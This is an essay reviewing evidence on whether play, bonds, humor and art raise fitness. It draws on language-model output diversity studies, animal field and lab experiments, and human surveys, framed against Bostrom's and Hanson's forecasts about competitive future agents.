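In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues measured how similar language models' answers have become. They took 100 open-ended requests, such as for a slogan or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They used software to convert each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then scored how similar pairs of answers were. In 79 percent of cases, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different companies' models were also similar,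 with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most answers compared it to a river and a smaller group to a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) question how much this similarity means. They point out that two answers to the same request will look similar even if they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, between 20 and 32 percent still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. But nobody had collected human answers for comparison, and people asked for a metaphor about time might well write about rivers too.

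Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. Of 750 answers, 80.5 percent mentioned a river. Other ideas included sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and candles, many of them rare. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

Even the sameness that remains may not come from training for approval. Jiang and colleagues write that its causes are unclear because companies keep their training details private. The models may have learned from the same data or from one another's output. Testing the effect of training for approval would require comparing the same models before and after it.

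Jiang and colleagues did find one way such training could reduce variety. They had 25 people rate each answer in a large set. Reward models, the programs that score answers during training, matched human ratings less well when people disagreed, even when the answers were about equally good overall. This probably applies to a joke that some people love and others hate. A model trained on these scores could learn to avoid that joke, although many people would have preferred it to one that nobody minds.

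So far, however, the unusual ideas seem to have become rarer but not disappeared. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, with no new training. Users can easily ask for something other than a river, but this only helps if some of them still want it.

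## Field studies of animals: what play and bonds cost and return

Wild animals have competed for food, safety and mates for millions of years, and the young of many species still play. Biologists have tried to find out whether play raises fitness or lowers it too little to matter. They have measured the drawbacks of play and followed more and less playful animals into later life.

### Energy, danger and slower growth

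Martin (1984), in *The time and energy costs of play behaviour in the cat*, measured play in kittens aged 10 to 12 weeks. They played for 9 percent of the time. Play used about 4 percent of their daily energy, and at most 9 percent, not counting the energy that went into growth. Biologists have often argued that play takes so much time and energy that it must bring large benefits. Martin suggested that the benefits might be minor and still outweigh the little time and energy that play takes.

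By the formula for the two lineages, an activity that takes 4 percent of an animal's energy makes up for that energy if the other 96 percent becomes about 4.2 percent more productive. Benefits that small are easy to get. Some young mammals play more than kittens do. *Sex-Specific Variation of Social Play in Wild Immature Tibetan Macaques* reports that across several species, including wolves, marmots and meerkats, play takes up to 18 percent of an infant's day and 10 percent of a juvenile's.

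Play can also get an animal killed. The biologist Robert Harcourt recorded 102 attacks by South American sea lions on young fur seals, 26 of them fatal. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi, in *Playing on the Edge of the Sea*, report that 85 percent of these kills happened while the pups were playing in tidal pools. The risk per hour depends on how much time the pups spent playing there. An hour of this play was about six times as deadly as an hour of anything else if it took up half their time, and about fifty times as deadly if it took up a tenth. Some of the danger came from the place, since a sea lion could also have reached a pup resting in the same pool.

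A third drawback is slower growth. Andreas Berghänel and colleagues (2015) studied young Assamese macaques, which are Asian forest monkeys. As Llamazares-Martín and Palagi describe the results, monkeys that did more locomotor play, such as running and leaping, grew less. Males played more than females and lost more growth. But the playful monkeys acquired skills such as leaping sooner, a result that *A systematic review of play invitation signals in great apes* compares with findings in chimpanzees.

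When food was scarce, the macaques grew less, played less and took longer to learn to move well, according to *Prenatal stress effects in a wild, long-lived primate*, a later study of the same group. So play can be seen to slow growth only among monkeys that eat about equally well. Comparing well-fed macaques with hungry ones could make play seem to help growth.

Sometimes an infant's play takes extra energy from its mother. Bornean orangutans are the most solitary great apes, and a mother usually has one dependent infant, which has nobody its own age to play with unless she meets a neighbor. *Maternal ranging strategies facilitate offspring social play at energetic cost* (Jacobson, Ashbury and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 15 years of records on 31 mother-infant pairs, about 32,600 hours in all. Mothers traveled farther and fed less on days when they met a neighbor, and the difference was larger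 if the infants played. If the estimates are on the logarithmic scale usual for such models, they imply that a mother traveled about 20 percent farther on a day with company but no play than on a day alone, and about 40 percent farther on a day with play.

These mothers seem to meet on purpose. The day before a play session, they tended to head toward the other mother's home area, and afterward they turned back toward their own. Mothers whose infants were close in age also shared space more. The extra travel comes to only roughly 2.5 percent of the year's total, because infants played together on about 6 percent of days. Still, adult females appear to gain little from each other's company, so it is hard to see why they would make the trip if play did nothing for their young.

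### Playful young and their later lives

Some of the longest records that link play to offspring come from Shark Bay in Western Australia. Male bottlenose dolphins there work in twos and threes to herd a single female, keeping her with them for hours or weeks. They move in step and use popping sounds to signal her to stay close. Juveniles play at herding years before they can breed. They take turns in the male and female roles, although young males take the male role more often than young females do.

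In *Juvenile social play predicts adult reproductive success in male bottlenose dolphins*, Holmes and colleagues (2024) used 32 years of data and found that males who spent more time playing the male role as juveniles fathered more offspring as adults. Males with stronger social bonds were also more likely to coordinate their movements during this play. The team observed play from 1998 to 2003 and had up to 22 years of genetic paternity data for each male, Holmes says in the Sarasota Dolphin Research Program's *Playful Young Male Dolphins in Western Australia Grow Up to Have More Offspring*. Such long studies are needed because males do not mature until they are 12 to 15 years old. Juveniles made popping sounds erratically, while adults make them at a regular rhythm, so young males probably need practice.

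The playful males may also have fathered more young because they were sociable, which could have led them both to play more and to have good allies, even if the play taught them nothing. Shark Bay males form alliances with males they were close to as juveniles, according to the University of Bristol's *Juvenile dolphins who play together are more successful adults*. Males with strong bonds have the greatest reproductive success, according to *Allied male dolphins use synchronous displays to strengthen social bonds*. Many juveniles die before adulthood, as Holmes told Smaglik for *Dolphins Who Practice Courtship When Young Reproduce More as Adults*. If play contributes to some of those deaths, comparing only males that reached adulthood will not count that harm.

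Fagen and Fagen (2009), in *Play behaviour and multi-year juvenile survival in free-ranging brown bears*, followed young bears at Pack Creek in Alaska from 1985 to 1994 and found that those that played more were more likely to survive to independence. An earlier analysis had found the same for the cubs' first year. The Fagens concluded that the bears' condition, litter size, salmon supply and differences between mothers did not fully explain the link. This is better evidence than a correlation alone, but the group was small. About 30 bears gathered at the creek, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brown Bears Eternally Playful, Say Researchers*, and not all were young.

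Elissa Cameron and colleagues reported in 2008 that feral foals that played more were in better condition later. Their paper's title, *Maternal investment results in better foal condition through increased play behaviour in horses*, implies that the mother's investment increases play, which then improves condition. That may be right, but extra milk could also make a foal both more playful and healthier as a yearling, without the play improving its health.

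Belding's ground squirrels are a burrowing species of the American West. In *Play behavior and motor development in juvenile Belding's ground squirrels*, Nunes and colleagues (2004) gave juveniles boxes to climb. The juveniles climbed larger boxes as the play period went on, which supports the idea that they choose the play that challenges them most. An animal that seeks out harder tasks as it improves is behaving like a learner, and a good diet alone would not obviously produce that pattern. Other studies of ground squirrels have linked play to later reproductive success, according to *Play partner preferences among groups of unfamiliar juvenile male rats*.

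### Healthy animals play more

Part of the usual definition of play is that animals do it when they are relaxed, safe and not in urgent need. Researchers therefore treat a drop in play as a sign of poor welfare, as *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor* describes. If hunger and illness reduce both play and survival, playful animals will survive more often even if play itself doesn't help them.

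Suppose half of a group of cubs are well fed and half are hungry. Of the well-fed cubs, 80 percent survive and three quarters play a lot. Of the hungry ones, 40 percent survive and one quarter play a lot. Even if play has no effect on any cub's chances of survival, 70 percent of the playful cubs survive, compared with 50 percent of the others. Researchers can remove this false effect by comparing only cubs that are equally well fed, but some of it will remain if they can judge a wild bear's condition only roughly.

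Food affects play directly, at least in deer. Dietland Müller-Schwarze and colleagues gave white-tailed fawns a third less milk than usual. The fawns cut their play by 35 percent and their general activity by 9 percent, grazed 62 percent more, and made up nearly all of the lost energy. This bears on Hanson's forecast of subsistence wages because it suggests that animals under pressure cut back on play early but keep a good deal of it. However, one temporary shortage is weak evidence of what would happen over many generations of selection.

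Scarcity can also increase play. Patrick Bateson, Martin and Michelle Young interrupted the milk supply of mother cats at the start of their kittens' sixth week. In the eighth week, these kittens played with objects more than others did. Perhaps a kitten takes an early end to milk as a sign that it will soon have to hunt. In a species like this, poor conditions could make play look less useful than it is. Researchers therefore have to work out the direction of the error for each species. A stronger test is to withhold play itself, as experimenters have done with young rats.

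### Studies that found no benefit

Meerkats, small African mongooses that live in groups, ought to be a good case for the practice theory, because they play-fight when young and fight over who gets to breed as adults. Lynda Sharpe studied wild meerkats and published two papers in 2005 whose titles state her results: *Play fighting does not affect subsequent fighting success in wild meerkats* and *Play does not enhance social cohesion in a cooperative mammal*. In her own account of the dolphin study, Holmes cites meerkats as a species in which play appears to make no difference.

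These results count against two of the most popular explanations for play, in a species where both were plausible. Meerkats may still play to prepare for something Sharpe did not measure, such as escaping from predators. But proposing another function after every negative result would make the claim that play has a function impossible to disprove.

Otters are a less obvious case because they keep playing as adults. They lie on their backs and pass stones quickly between their paws. In *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters*, Allison, Reed and colleagues (2020) watched 50 captive otters at three British sites, then tested whether the best jugglers were also the best at extracting food. The otters had to open medicine bottles, tennis balls with slits and pairs of Duplo bricks to reach the minced meat inside.

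Frequent jugglers solved the puzzles no faster than the others. The researchers had expected Asian small-clawed otters, which pick crabs and shellfish apart, to juggle more than smooth-coated otters, which catch fish, but the two species juggled about equally often. This comparison is weak because only six of the 50 otters were smooth-coated. Otters juggled more when they were hungry. Allison and colleagues suggest that juggling may be misdirected foraging, and that it may still help the young develop their movements. If they are right about the adults, juggling resembles Pinker's cheesecake, a by-product of a useful appetite. Juggling also has almost no downside in a zoo, so nothing there would eliminate it.

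Small studies cannot settle whether the benefits of play outweigh its harms. If the harm is only a few percent, a benefit of a few percent is enough to offset it, and differences that small are very hard to detect in the field. Researchers would need almost 10,000 animals in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between survival rates of 52 and 50 percent. With 15 in each group, they could reliably detect only a gap about as wide as 75 percent against 25. A small study that finds no benefit therefore does not show that play is useless. For the same reason, a small study that does find a benefit has probably overestimated it.

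### Play among tolerant and quarrelsome species

Species differ in how fiercely their members compete, which allows a rough test of Bostrom's worry. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi contrast lowland gorillas, whose males compete hard for mates, with bonobos and ring-tailed lemurs, which rely less on aggression. Adult bonobos and lemurs play often, but adult gorillas rarely do, because a play fight could turn into a real one. Among macaques, young Japanese macaques, which live in strict hierarchies, play less than young Tonkean macaques, which are more easygoing.

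But competition does not reduce all play. In species where males fight over females, young males often play more than young females, and more roughly. So rivalry seems to push play toward combat training in the young and to suppress it in adults, who have more to lose if play is misunderstood. This comparison covers only a handful of species, which also differ in many other ways. Japanese macaque mothers, for instance, keep their infants close, which by itself leaves fewer chances to play. And the rivals in Bostrom's scenario might compete through investment or invention, where a joke taken badly is unlikely to lead to physical injury.

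### Bonds between adults

Field biologists have stronger evidence for the benefits of friendship than for those of play. In 2003 Joan Silk, Susan Alberts and Jeanne Altmann published an analysis of 16 years of records on wild baboons in Amboseli, Kenya. Infants of more sociable mothers were more likely to survive, regardless of the mother's rank, group or environmental conditions. Researchers have since linked social bonds to the survival of offspring or to long life in female baboons, horses and rock hyraxes. *Early Social Networks Predict Survival in Wild Bottlenose Dolphins* reviews these findings and extends the link to young dolphins.

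The objection about health applies here too, since a sick baboon has less energy for company. More contact is also not always better. *Lifetime stability of social traits in bottlenose dolphins* points out that different kinds of social connection can affect survival differently. But these bonds take time that animals could spend feeding, and similar benefits appear in distantly related species, so good health is unlikely to explain them all.

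Dolphin displays also hint at whether music bonds groups or advertises their strength. Allied males in Shark Bay perform displays in unison, and about a third of these bouts occur with no female present, according to *Allied male dolphins use synchronous displays*. When a female could see more of the display, the bouts were shorter and the males were no more precise. This fits bonding better than showing off to females, though rival males might still be watching.

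Adult female orangutans in Borneo gain little from friends. They face almost no danger from predators, do not form coalitions against males and do not groom one another to build alliances. When they are with others, they feed less and their stress rises. They spend most of their time alone with their young, and Jacobson and colleagues conclude that they seek out neighbors largely for their infants' sake. Selection has preserved friendship among baboons, where it helps them raise infants, but orangutans have little of it. A future population of agents who could feed, defend and repair themselves alone might also gain little from friendship.

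### When the task disappears

Young dolphins may play at herding because it prepares them for herding as adults, when males must keep a female close to father her young. If so, the same play in a population that reproduced some other way would use energy without any benefit. Herding is also coercive, so selection for good practice does not necessarily favor play that anyone would admire.

Among orangutans, play seems to vary with the tasks adults do. According to *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*, young orangutans at Suaq in Sumatra, where adults use sticks as tools to get food, keep playing with objects to a later age than those at Tuanan in Borneo. At both sites, the young almost stop playing alone at about six or seven, around the time they are weaned. The forests also differ, so tool use may not be the whole reason for the difference in play. If it is part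 of the reason, play changes with the work adults do and fades once the young have learned what they need.

Even if the task remains, play will last only if it is the most efficient way to learn it. A young male dolphin cannot copy an older male's sense of rhythm directly, so he has to make his pop calls badly for years first. He can do this partly because his mother feeds him at the start. *The practicality of practice*, which models play as practice, cites the suggestion that play is common in young mammals because their mothers' milk gives them a reliable supply of energy. An upload copied from a trained adult would skip the years of practice.

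Young male dolphins also strengthen friendships as they play, and these friendships later become lifelong alliances. Holmes wants to find out whether play helps them choose their friends. Copying a skill from someone else would not replace these bonds, because the skill brings no history with a particular ally. Two uploads copied as a pair could keep their shared past, but they would still have to find out whether they could trust anyone else.

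## Controlled experiments: what happens when the activity is withheld or changed

Wild animals that play a lot or have many friends may just be healthier. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding which animals get to play or choose a partner. If the groups turn out differently, the treatment caused the difference, at least in that species and setting. But most of these experiments take something away from animals that evolved to want it. Bostrom's fitness-maximizers would never have wanted it, so harm to deprived animals doesn't show that fitness-maximizers would be harmed without it.

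### Raising rats without play

Young rats play by wrestling, each trying to nuzzle the back of the other's neck while defending its own. The easiest way to prevent this is to keep a young rat alone, and rats that grow up alone have many problems as adults. But they also miss grooming, warmth and all other company, as Bekoff pointed out in 1976, so their problems may have little to do with play.

Experimenters have therefore tried to deprive animals of play but not of company. One method is to divide the cage with a wall with holes, so that two rats can see, hear, smell and slightly touch each other but cannot wrestle. Marquardt, VanRyzin and colleagues (2023) used 196 rats in *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior*. Some spent two weeks or a little over three weeks behind such a wall, some spent the same time alone, and the rest lived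 in pairs as usual. All of them then lived with other rats until they were tested as adults.

Males that had been kept behind the wall mounted females less as adults. After the longer separation, the share that ejaculated during the tests was also below the 90 percent the researchers considered normal. The females' sexual behavior didn't change, and neither sex became more anxious or worse at recognizing objects and other rats.

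Some of the other results were less consistent. Males spent unusually long near an unfamiliar rat after two weeks behind the wall, but not after the longer separation, although one would expect at least as strong an effect. In the aggression test, which included only males, those from behind the wall also seemed more aggressive toward intruders, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Males kept alone were clearly more aggressive. In a separate test, young rats from behind the wall were slow to free a cage mate from a box under dripping cool water, but after six days they were about as quick as the others.

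A wall also stops rats from huddling and grooming each other. In *The Role of Play-Derived Experiences*, a thesis from Sergio Pellis's laboratory in Canada, Stark (2021) notes that stress hormones stay high in rats kept in divided cages. Some of the harm may therefore come from stress.

Another method is to house a young rat with an adult, which will huddle and groom but is a poor playmate. *Adult-Juvenile Play Fighting in Rats* (Pellis, Williams and Pellis, 2017) compared such pairs with pairs of young rats. By Stark's account of the results, an adult made about six playful attacks in ten minutes, while a young partner made more than 40. Adults also pinned the young rats too firmly for them to reverse roles.

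Bell and colleagues used this method to separate the effects of play from those of company. *Plasticity in the prefrontal cortex of adult rats* describes how they housed young rats with one or three siblings or with one or three adults. They then examined the prefrontal cortex, a brain region that helps with planning and self-control. Its neurons receive signals through branches called dendrites, many of which are pruned as the brain grows. In the middle of the prefrontal cortex, rats housed with playful siblings had pruned more than rats housed with adults, and one sibling had the same effect as three. In a neighboring area, the dendrites varied with the number of companions, whatever their age.

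According to Stark, later studies repeated these findings. A similar experiment with hamsters found the same lack of pruning in the middle area. If one playmate is enough, competition might preserve only the minimum amount of play necessary.

Male rats can't grow up with adult males, because repeated defeats would stress them. Stark therefore paired playful Long-Evans rats with partners of the same age and sex from the Fischer 344 strain, which plays little, probably for genetic reasons. She compared ten Long-Evans males raised this way with eight raised with a partner of their own strain. At about 80 days old, each met an unfamiliar male in an enclosure that belonged to neither. Males usually use rough play to settle who is dominant in such meetings.

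Both groups played about equally often. But encounters that involved a rat raised with a Fischer partner more often turned into aggression and biting, and that rat was usually responsible. The sample was small, and Stark used one-sided tests where she had predicted the direction of a difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain. She found similar social deficits in females.

Stark, Brinkman and colleagues (2022), in *Atypical play experiences in the juvenile period*, also found less pruning in both males and females raised with Fischer partners. Only the dendrites at the top of each neuron differed. Earlier studies, which used more stressful methods, had found changes at the base as well, and Stark and colleagues suspect that stress caused them.

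The evidence that play shapes a rat's social skills is fairly strong, because several methods with different flaws support the same conclusion. It is weaker as evidence about fitness, since the researchers measured fights, mounting and neurons rather than numbers of offspring. Some results are also weak. *Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour* reports only "modest" consequences from three weeks without social play. The researchers expected deprivation to do more harm to rats without a gene linked to autism and schizophrenia than to rats with it, but with one exception it did not.

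### How much play, and what kind?

In a Utrecht experiment, *Social play behavior is critical for the development of prefrontal inhibitory synapses*, young rats went without play from day 21 to day 42 and then lived with other rats until adulthood. As adults, they had weaker signals of the kind that limit neurons' activity in the prefrontal cortex. Rats deprived in this way learn a task as well as others, but they use a simpler strategy when the rewarded choice changes. One hour of play a day partly prevented this, according to *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor*. An hour is about 4 percent of the day, so a small amount of play may provide much of the benefit.

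Fairness may matter more than the amount of play. A rat that has pinned its partner sometimes stands on it with all four feet instead of keeping its hind feet on the floor. This makes the rat on top easier to topple, and the pinned rat's counterattack is two to three times as likely to succeed. *Play partner preferences among groups of unfamiliar juvenile male rats* attributes the changes in brain and behavior to this kind of turn-taking, especially when both partners get equal turns.

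Playful company does not help every rat. In *Quality not quantity*, Ham, Szabo and colleagues (2024) found that Fischer rats raised with Long-Evans partners had poorer social skills and less pruning than those raised with other Fischer rats. They also played less, and less well, because the two strains' styles of play didn't match.

Fischer rats are a rare example of animals that inherit a weak drive to play, which makes them the closest match in these experiments to the rivals in Bostrom's argument. They do better among their own kind than among playful rats. This result doesn't show whether a population of Fischer rats would match a population of Long-Evans rats in social skill or number of young, which is the comparison needed to test his argument.

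Plenty of play doesn't guarantee good social skills either. *Early-age social play influences rat cognition* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an experiment in which rats grew up in large groups with ample opportunity to play. About 20 percent of them still tended to turn playful encounters into fights, and these rats' neurons had larger dendrites than those of the others. Perhaps they learned little because they played badly, but some inherited difference could also have caused both the fighting and the larger dendrites.

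### Children who make a task harder

A rat that gives up its firm footing makes its task harder in order to keep a game going. Children also make their tasks harder, even when they play alone. *Exploratory play, rational action, and efficient search* (Chu and Schulz, 2020) reported that children at play went to needless trouble that they avoided when the same task had a purpose. Chu and Schulz published the experiments in full in *Not Playing by the Rules* (2023).

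In one experiment, 38 four- and five-year-olds fetched pencils and stickers. Some pencils stood in a cup within reach and others hung high on a wall. The stickers lay in the middle of a spiral path marked on a carpet, but a child could walk straight to them. Each child did one task to help the experimenter and the other as a game. When helping, 18 percent of the children took the harder way, compared with 66 percent when playing. Nobody followed the spiral when helping, but 12 of the 19 children who fetched stickers as a game did something harder than walking straight there, including one who went around the spiral five times and another who walked it backward. With the pencils, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

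In a second experiment, 40 children each did two search tasks. One task was to find a ball, which might be in a single drawer on one side of the room or in one of twelve on the other. The other task was to find a button that played music, on a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight. Each child did one task because they needed the ball or the music for another toy, and then did the other as a game of hide-and-seek. When they needed what they were looking for, 23 percent started with the larger set, compared with 60 percent when the search was a game. Chu and Schulz repeated the experiment with 40 new children and got 25 and 75 percent. Most of the children knew which search was easier, including most of those who chose the harder one.

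Three-year-olds mostly chose the larger set either way. They may not have understood that it would take longer, or they may have treated everything as a game.

The experimenters used the words "play" and "game", so children may partly have been acting out what they think those words mean. Chu and Schulz doubt that different wording would have changed much. The children also didn't behave randomly, but set themselves a harder problem and then solved it efficiently. Almost all who followed the spiral stayed on it, and most who chose the toy with eight buttons tried the buttons in order.

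Chu and Schulz suggest that inventing pointless problems helps people think of new ideas, because it leads them to look where they otherwise wouldn't. Someone who explores only where useful information seems likely will miss whatever they had no reason to expect. The novelty bonus in the worm experiment worked in a similar way. But the children's experiments didn't test Chu and Schulz's proposal, since nobody measured whether the children who took the long way later had better ideas. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Play* calls it speculative.

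These experiments give stronger support to Bostrom's premise that play uses up resources than to the idea that it has a hidden function. They also suggest that play may use up less than it appears to, because by the age of four or five most children stop making things harder when the result matters. An agent that behaved this way would waste effort mainly when little depended on the result. Such moments might be rare in an economy where wages only just cover a worker's upkeep.

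### Finches that chose their partners

In Frank's theory, love makes promises believable, but attachment may also affect how hard partners work once they are together. Zebra finches, small Australian songbirds, pair for life and raise their young together. Females differ in which males they find attractive, and searching for a particular partner takes time they could spend breeding. Roberts (2015), in *The Fitness Effects of Love*, asks whether such choosiness is "a costly waste of time and energy".

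Ihle, Kempenaers and Forstmeier (2015), in *Fitness Benefits of Mate Choice for Compatibility in a Socially Monogamous Species*, let 160 finches each choose a partner from among 20 birds of the opposite sex. They identified pairs by which birds preened each other. Half of the females kept the male they had chosen, and the rest each got a male that another female had chosen. Every bird had therefore attracted a partner, so the assigned partners were no worse on average than the chosen ones. Many earlier experiments had assigned partners that no animal may have wanted, which made free choice look better than it was.

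Each pair then spent a few months in its own cage, so that the assigned birds had time to bond, and about five months breeding in a shared aviary. The team ran the whole procedure twice with the same birds. Of the 50 pairs in each group, 46 chosen and 38 assigned pairs stayed together, and the comparison covers only these.

Birds that had chosen their partner raised 37 percent more young to independence. The advantage was 45 percent for males and 30 percent for females, though the female figure could have been due to chance. The table shows where in the breeding cycle the groups differed.

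| | Chosen partner | Assigned partner |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs laid per female in a season | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Clutches with an infertile egg | 8% | 23% |
| Embryos that died before hatching | 20% | 22% |
| Chicks that died after hatching | 32% | 52% |

In an earlier experiment, the team had moved freshly laid eggs between nests and found that deaths before hatching depended mostly on a chick's genetic parents, while deaths after hatching depended mostly on the birds that raised it. The timing of the deaths therefore suggests that free choice led to better care rather than better-matched genes. Chicks with chosen parents had a 68 percent survival rate, compared with 48 percent for those with assigned parents. That 1.4-fold difference is about enough to account for the whole advantage.

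Most chick deaths occurred within two days of hatching, apparently from hunger. On hatching days, researchers found assigned males at the nest in 30 percent of checks and chosen males in 42 percent. Assigned females responded less warmly to their partners' courtship, and assigned males spent more time courting other females.

This resembles the effect of attachment in people, who also tend to work harder for a partner they want. But it doesn't show what a finch feels, and chosen partners might simply work together better. The evidence for better teamwork is weak. Pairs that stayed close and moved in step raised only slightly more young, which could be due to chance, and pairs that had been together longer did no better than new ones.

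If choosing a partner really raises a finch's output by 37 percent, the formula for the two lineages implies that choosing could take up to 27 percent of the finch's resources without losing its advantage. It probably takes much less. Forstmeier, Wang and colleagues made preferred males scarce for some females and found that choosiness did them little harm (*Fitness costs of female choosiness are low in a socially monogamous songbird*, 2021).

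The assigned finches may have put in less effort because they had the wrong partner, which complicates this calculation. Ihle and colleagues think that holding back could itself be a mistake. A bird that pairs for life has little reason to save its effort for a better partner, and the finches didn't make up for their lost young when they could choose freely in a later season. A finch that fed its chicks equally well with any partner might have lost little from being assigned one. The experiment therefore shows that finches that care about their partner do badly with the wrong one, but not that they would outbreed finches that had never cared.

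Results from other species are mixed. *Free mate choice does not influence reproductive success in humans* reports that most experiments with insects, mammals, fish and birds found that free choice helped, although many had the flaw that Ihle and colleagues avoided. They know of two earlier experiments without this flaw, both on invertebrates, and neither found a benefit from compatible partners.

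### Laughter, singing and pain

The finches' advantage came from caring for their chicks, while laughter and music may help by bonding people who might otherwise not cooperate. Dunbar (2022), in *Laughter and its role in the evolution of human social bonding*, starts from grooming in monkeys and apes, which releases endorphins, the body's own painkillers. Grooming takes so much time that it limits group size. Dunbar proposes that early humans turned the play sounds of monkeys and apes into shared laughter, perhaps about 2.5 million years ago, and could then bond more group members in the same time.

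Endorphins in the brain are hard to measure, so researchers test how much pain people can bear before and after they laugh. If laughter raises this pain threshold, endorphins are a likely cause. In two experiments in *Laughter influences social bonding but not prosocial generosity to friends and strangers*, laughter changed people's pain thresholds. The second experiment confirmed that laughter also made people feel closer to their group. Men laughed less than women at a comedy video and bonded less.

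Pain tests measure endorphin release only indirectly, since distraction, a better mood or the physical effort of laughing could also make pain easier to bear. But *In sync through laughter* cites other evidence for the endorphin theory, from research in which laughter released the body's own opioids, which include endorphins.

It is less clear that laughing together changes what people do for one another, which it must do at some point if the bond is to raise fitness. In the laughter experiments, neither the change in pain threshold nor the feeling of closeness strongly predicted how generously people gave to strangers. People who feel close might still help each other in an emergency or stay in touch longer, which a single donation would not measure.

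In a study published in 2015, Eiluned Pearce, Jacques Launay and Dunbar followed new adult education classes in singing, crafts and creative writing for seven months. People in the singing classes felt close to one another sooner than people in the other classes, who later caught up. If this holds generally, singing is useful mainly to groups that need to bond quickly. Groups with more time could meet regularly to do something else, such as crafts, which also produce things that people can use or sell.

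### Does amusement help people solve problems?

Humor might also help people compete by making them more inventive. Psychologists have tested this with the candle task, in which people have to fix a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf, but many people see the box only as a container.

In *Positive Affect and Creative Problem Solving*, people who had just watched a funny film were more likely to solve the task than people who had watched another film or none. *Positive affect facilitates creative problem solving* (Isen, Daubman and Nowicki, 1987) reports similar results from four experiments, which also tested whether people could find a word that links several others. Physical exercise, meant to excite people without cheering them up, did not help, so being more alert did not by itself explain the benefit.

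These findings became widely accepted. *Hedonic tone and activation level in the mood creativity link* describes mood as one of the "least disputed predictors" of creativity. But when other researchers measured people's moods just before giving them insight problems, which require the same sort of sudden change of view as the candle task, people in better moods did worse. These were people's own moods, whereas the comedy experiments induced them, so this was not an exact repeat. The result suggests that the benefit depends on the kind of problem or the source of the mood, and that joking won't reliably make a team more inventive.

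Where amusement helped, other things helped too. Isen and colleagues found that a small bag of candy also improved people's performance, so the benefit probably came from the good mood rather than the humor. In the earlier candle experiment, people also solved the problem more often when the experimenters arranged the objects more helpfully.

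## Surveys and population studies: who survives and who has children

Selection acts over whole lifetimes, while an experiment like the candle task lasts only minutes. Researchers can't assign people to decades of humor or friendship, so they compare people who already differ in these and count their sexual partners, their children or the years they live. The number of children is the closest of these measures to fitness. Survival matters to selection mainly until people have stopped having children and their children no longer need them. The number of partners is the weakest measure, though most studies of humor and art have relied on it.

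### Partners are not children

Without contraception, a man with more partners can usually expect more children. A woman gains less from extra partners, because one man can father as many children as she can bear. With reliable contraception, a man's extra partners may lead to no births. Researchers who count partners in rich countries therefore have to assume that people who attract many partners today resemble those who had many children in the past.

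That assumption can fail. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* (Lidborg et al.) combined research on men's physical traits. Its results suggest that tall men may have more partners in industrialized countries, but not more children in traditional societies such as hunter-gatherer groups. Only strength and muscularity seemed to matter in both kinds of society.

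Contraception also makes the effect of love on births less direct. *Proximate and Ultimate Perspectives on Romantic Love* points out that where family planning is common, new lovers have sex but usually don't conceive right away. Love may still lead to children if it keeps the couple together until they want some.

### Funny students and professional comedians

Greengross and Miller (2011), in *Humor ability reveals intelligence, predicts mating success, and is higher in males*, tested 400 students at the University of New Mexico, half of them women. The students had ten minutes to write captions for three New Yorker cartoons, and six judges rated how funny each caption was without knowing who wrote it. The students also took tests of vocabulary and abstract reasoning and answered questions about their sex lives, including their number of partners and one-night stands.

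Funnier students scored higher on tests of vocabulary (a correlation of 0.38) and reasoning (0.25). They also had slightly more "mating success", which meant mostly casual sex. That correlation was 0.13 for men and 0.14 for women, and humor accounted for about 3 percent of the differences between students. The study measured partners rather than children, and Greengross and Miller had said in advance that contraception might prevent any effect on the number of children.

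Age explains part of this small link. Older male students were funnier and had had more time to find partners, but the main analysis did not adjust for age. Adjusting for it using the published correlations lowers the figure to about 0.08 for men and 0.12 for women. Greengross and Miller also concluded that intelligence attracts partners mainly when people show it through humor. But men who scored higher on either intelligence test did not have noticeably more partners, so there was little attraction for humor to explain.

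In his dissertation, Greengross (2009) compared students with stand-up comedians. The comedians were funnier, but humor was correlated with intelligence only among the students. Perhaps the comedians were all intelligent enough that the remaining differences didn't matter, or perhaps years on stage matter more than intelligence. If practice can make people funny regardless of their intelligence, humor is a less reliable sign of intelligence among people who practice it.

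The comedians also scored higher on openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity and a taste for new ideas. According to PsyPost's *people with high openness to experience tend to have fewer children*, very open people feel less drawn to the rewards of parenthood. They have shorter relationships but not more partners. If openness is partly inherited and this pattern lasts, selection is now working against a trait associated with comedy, though it may not have done so in the past.

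### Poets, painters and status

Daniel Nettle and Helen Clegg surveyed 425 British adults in 2006, including poets and visual artists. According to *The sexual selection of creativity*, poets and painters of both sexes had more sexual partners than people in other occupations. Art might attract lovers, but people who want many short relationships might also be more likely to become artists.

In 2011 Clegg, Nettle and Dorothy Miell compared 236 visual artists with one another. More successful men had more partners, but this wasn't true of the women. They measured success partly by exhibitions and by whether the artist worked professionally. Straffon objects that this measures status, so the results don't show that skill or creativity attracts anyone. If she is right, the same status gained in any other way should attract as many partners.

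People also favor artists more in general than when comparing them with people in specific professions. *The Collector Hypothesis* (Sorokowski, Luty and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants preferred artistic to non-artistic people on almost every scale when asked directly. But when they compared a musician with a teacher, a physician or a mechanic, they rated the musician below most of the other professions.

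### Ten thousand Swedish twins

The largest test of the theory that art evolved as a sexual display concerns music. *Did sexual selection shape human music?* (Mosing, Verweij and colleagues, 2015) reports results from more than 10,000 Swedish twins. The twins were tested on how well they could tell pitches, melodies and rhythms apart, and they rated their own musical achievement on a seven-point scale, from no involvement in music to major recognition as a professional.

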